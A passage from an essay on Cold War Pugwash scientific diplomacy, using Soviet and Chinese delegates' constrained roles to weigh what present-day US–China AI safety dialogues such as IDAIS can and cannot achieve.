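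American participants in the Pugwash conferences also had political troubles. A Senate report in the early 1960s called the conferences "communist conclaves". Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) add in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that the State Department forbade some government arms-control advisers to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Some members of the US delegation also kept in close touch with the White House.

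### Did the meetings achieve anything?

*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) cites scholars who connect the conferences with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Pugwash and its co-founder Joseph Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

The missile treaty is the best example of an idea passing from one side to the other. Evangelista and colleagues explain that the Soviet participants did not at first accept that missile defences could be dangerous. The Americans worked hard to persuade them that each side would be safer if it stayed vulnerable to retaliation, because neither would then dare to strike first. The treaty strictly limited missile defences.

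Historians disagree about how much difference any of this made. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* argues that scientists and other activists had an important influence on Soviet arms control, though many observers consider their influence negligible. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) points out that Pugwash's private meetings and complex structure make research difficult. Governments might also have reached the same agreements without the scientists. Rubinson has argued elsewhere that scientists on both sides helped keep nuclear deterrence dominant and make a complete test ban impossible, so influence did not necessarily mean success.

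Participants disagreed about whether the Soviet delegates' closeness to power was a weakness. The American physicist Victor Weisskopf thought they always represented their government, but he valued them for it because what was said to them could reach the top Soviet leaders. The dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov thought the state's control over them made the forum less useful. In a 1982 letter, which *Two Letters to the Pugwash* examines, he called the delegates "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". He wrote the letter for the anniversary meeting in Canada, but it never arrived there.

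Both men had a point, because a disciplined delegate is useful for passing on a proposal but much less useful for finding out whether Soviet scientists privately agree with it. Lüscher concludes that Pugwash let scientists establish contacts across the divide as well as serving as a stage for propaganda.

China used the Pugwash conferences in a similar way. Gordon Barrett found in *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* that senior Party officials helped choose the Chinese participants and shape their message between 1957 and 1964. He notes in *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* that the scientists still had some freedom because they held the conversations abroad and reported on them afterwards.

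A more recent precedent involves China. In May 1988 the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky was due to meet Chinese scientists to explore a dialogue on nuclear arms control, according to *Controlled Exchanges* (2019). China had not yet joined any international nuclear arms control agreement. The heads of the two countries' national academies of sciences arranged the meeting, so it had official backing from the start, much as BAAI's involvement gave IDAIS a recognised Chinese host.

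### Where the comparison fails

Governments owned the nuclear weapons that Pugwash scientists discussed. If the Soviet government accepted a test ban, it could order its laboratories to stop testing. But private companies build most of the leading AI models, and a professor from Tsinghua may know little about what DeepSeek plans to release. The Chinese government could force a company to comply, but it would first need to know what to ask for.

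Companies also compete within each country. A Soviet weapons designer had military secrets to protect, while an Alibaba engineer has to keep secrets from ByteDance as well as the United States. Even if Beijing and Washington both encouraged the engineer to discuss a safety problem, Alibaba might not allow it for commercial reasons.

AI also develops faster. At the 1958 conference, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed unofficial talks between small groups of Soviet and American scientists. Topchiev took the idea to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that June, and the Party leadership quickly agreed, but the first meeting did not take place until the end of 1960. During a similar delay today, developers would release several generations of AI models, so a safety proposal could be obsolete before anyone met to discuss it.

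The evidence also differs. Historians know about the twelve pages of instructions because Russian archives partly opened in the 1990s. No comparable document about Chinese AI scientists is public. University rules require travellers to respect the official line, but the fact that Soviet delegates received detailed scripts does not show that IDAIS participants do.

### What a constrained scientist can still do

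A scientist who cannot speak freely can still carry information home. In 1959, Topchiev passed one of Szilard's papers to the Party leadership even though its argument about deterrence contradicted Soviet policy. He protected himself by criticising the paper and advising against publishing it in the Soviet press. A Chinese scientist could pass on a foreign proposal on AI in the same way, and might find it safer to include objections.

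Scientists can also explain what the other side means by a technical term, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did with their glossaries. And they can test a proposal before either government has to take a position on it, so neither is embarrassed if the idea is bad. If an American suggests inspections of data centres, a Chinese colleague can explain which parts would be technically useless and which ones officials would probably reject.

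Scientists who talk with foreign colleagues can sometimes advise their own government against an expensive mistake. In the 1980s a committee of Soviet scientists in regular contact with American colleagues studied President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. According to Physics Today, it recommended that Moscow develop much cheaper countermeasures instead of trying to build a similar system.

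These scientists cannot commit their government or promise that a Chinese company will delay a model. They may not even be able to promise to attend the next meeting. Topchiev could write to Khrushchev directly, but he still needed the Party leadership's approval to invite a few Americans to Moscow for an unofficial talk.
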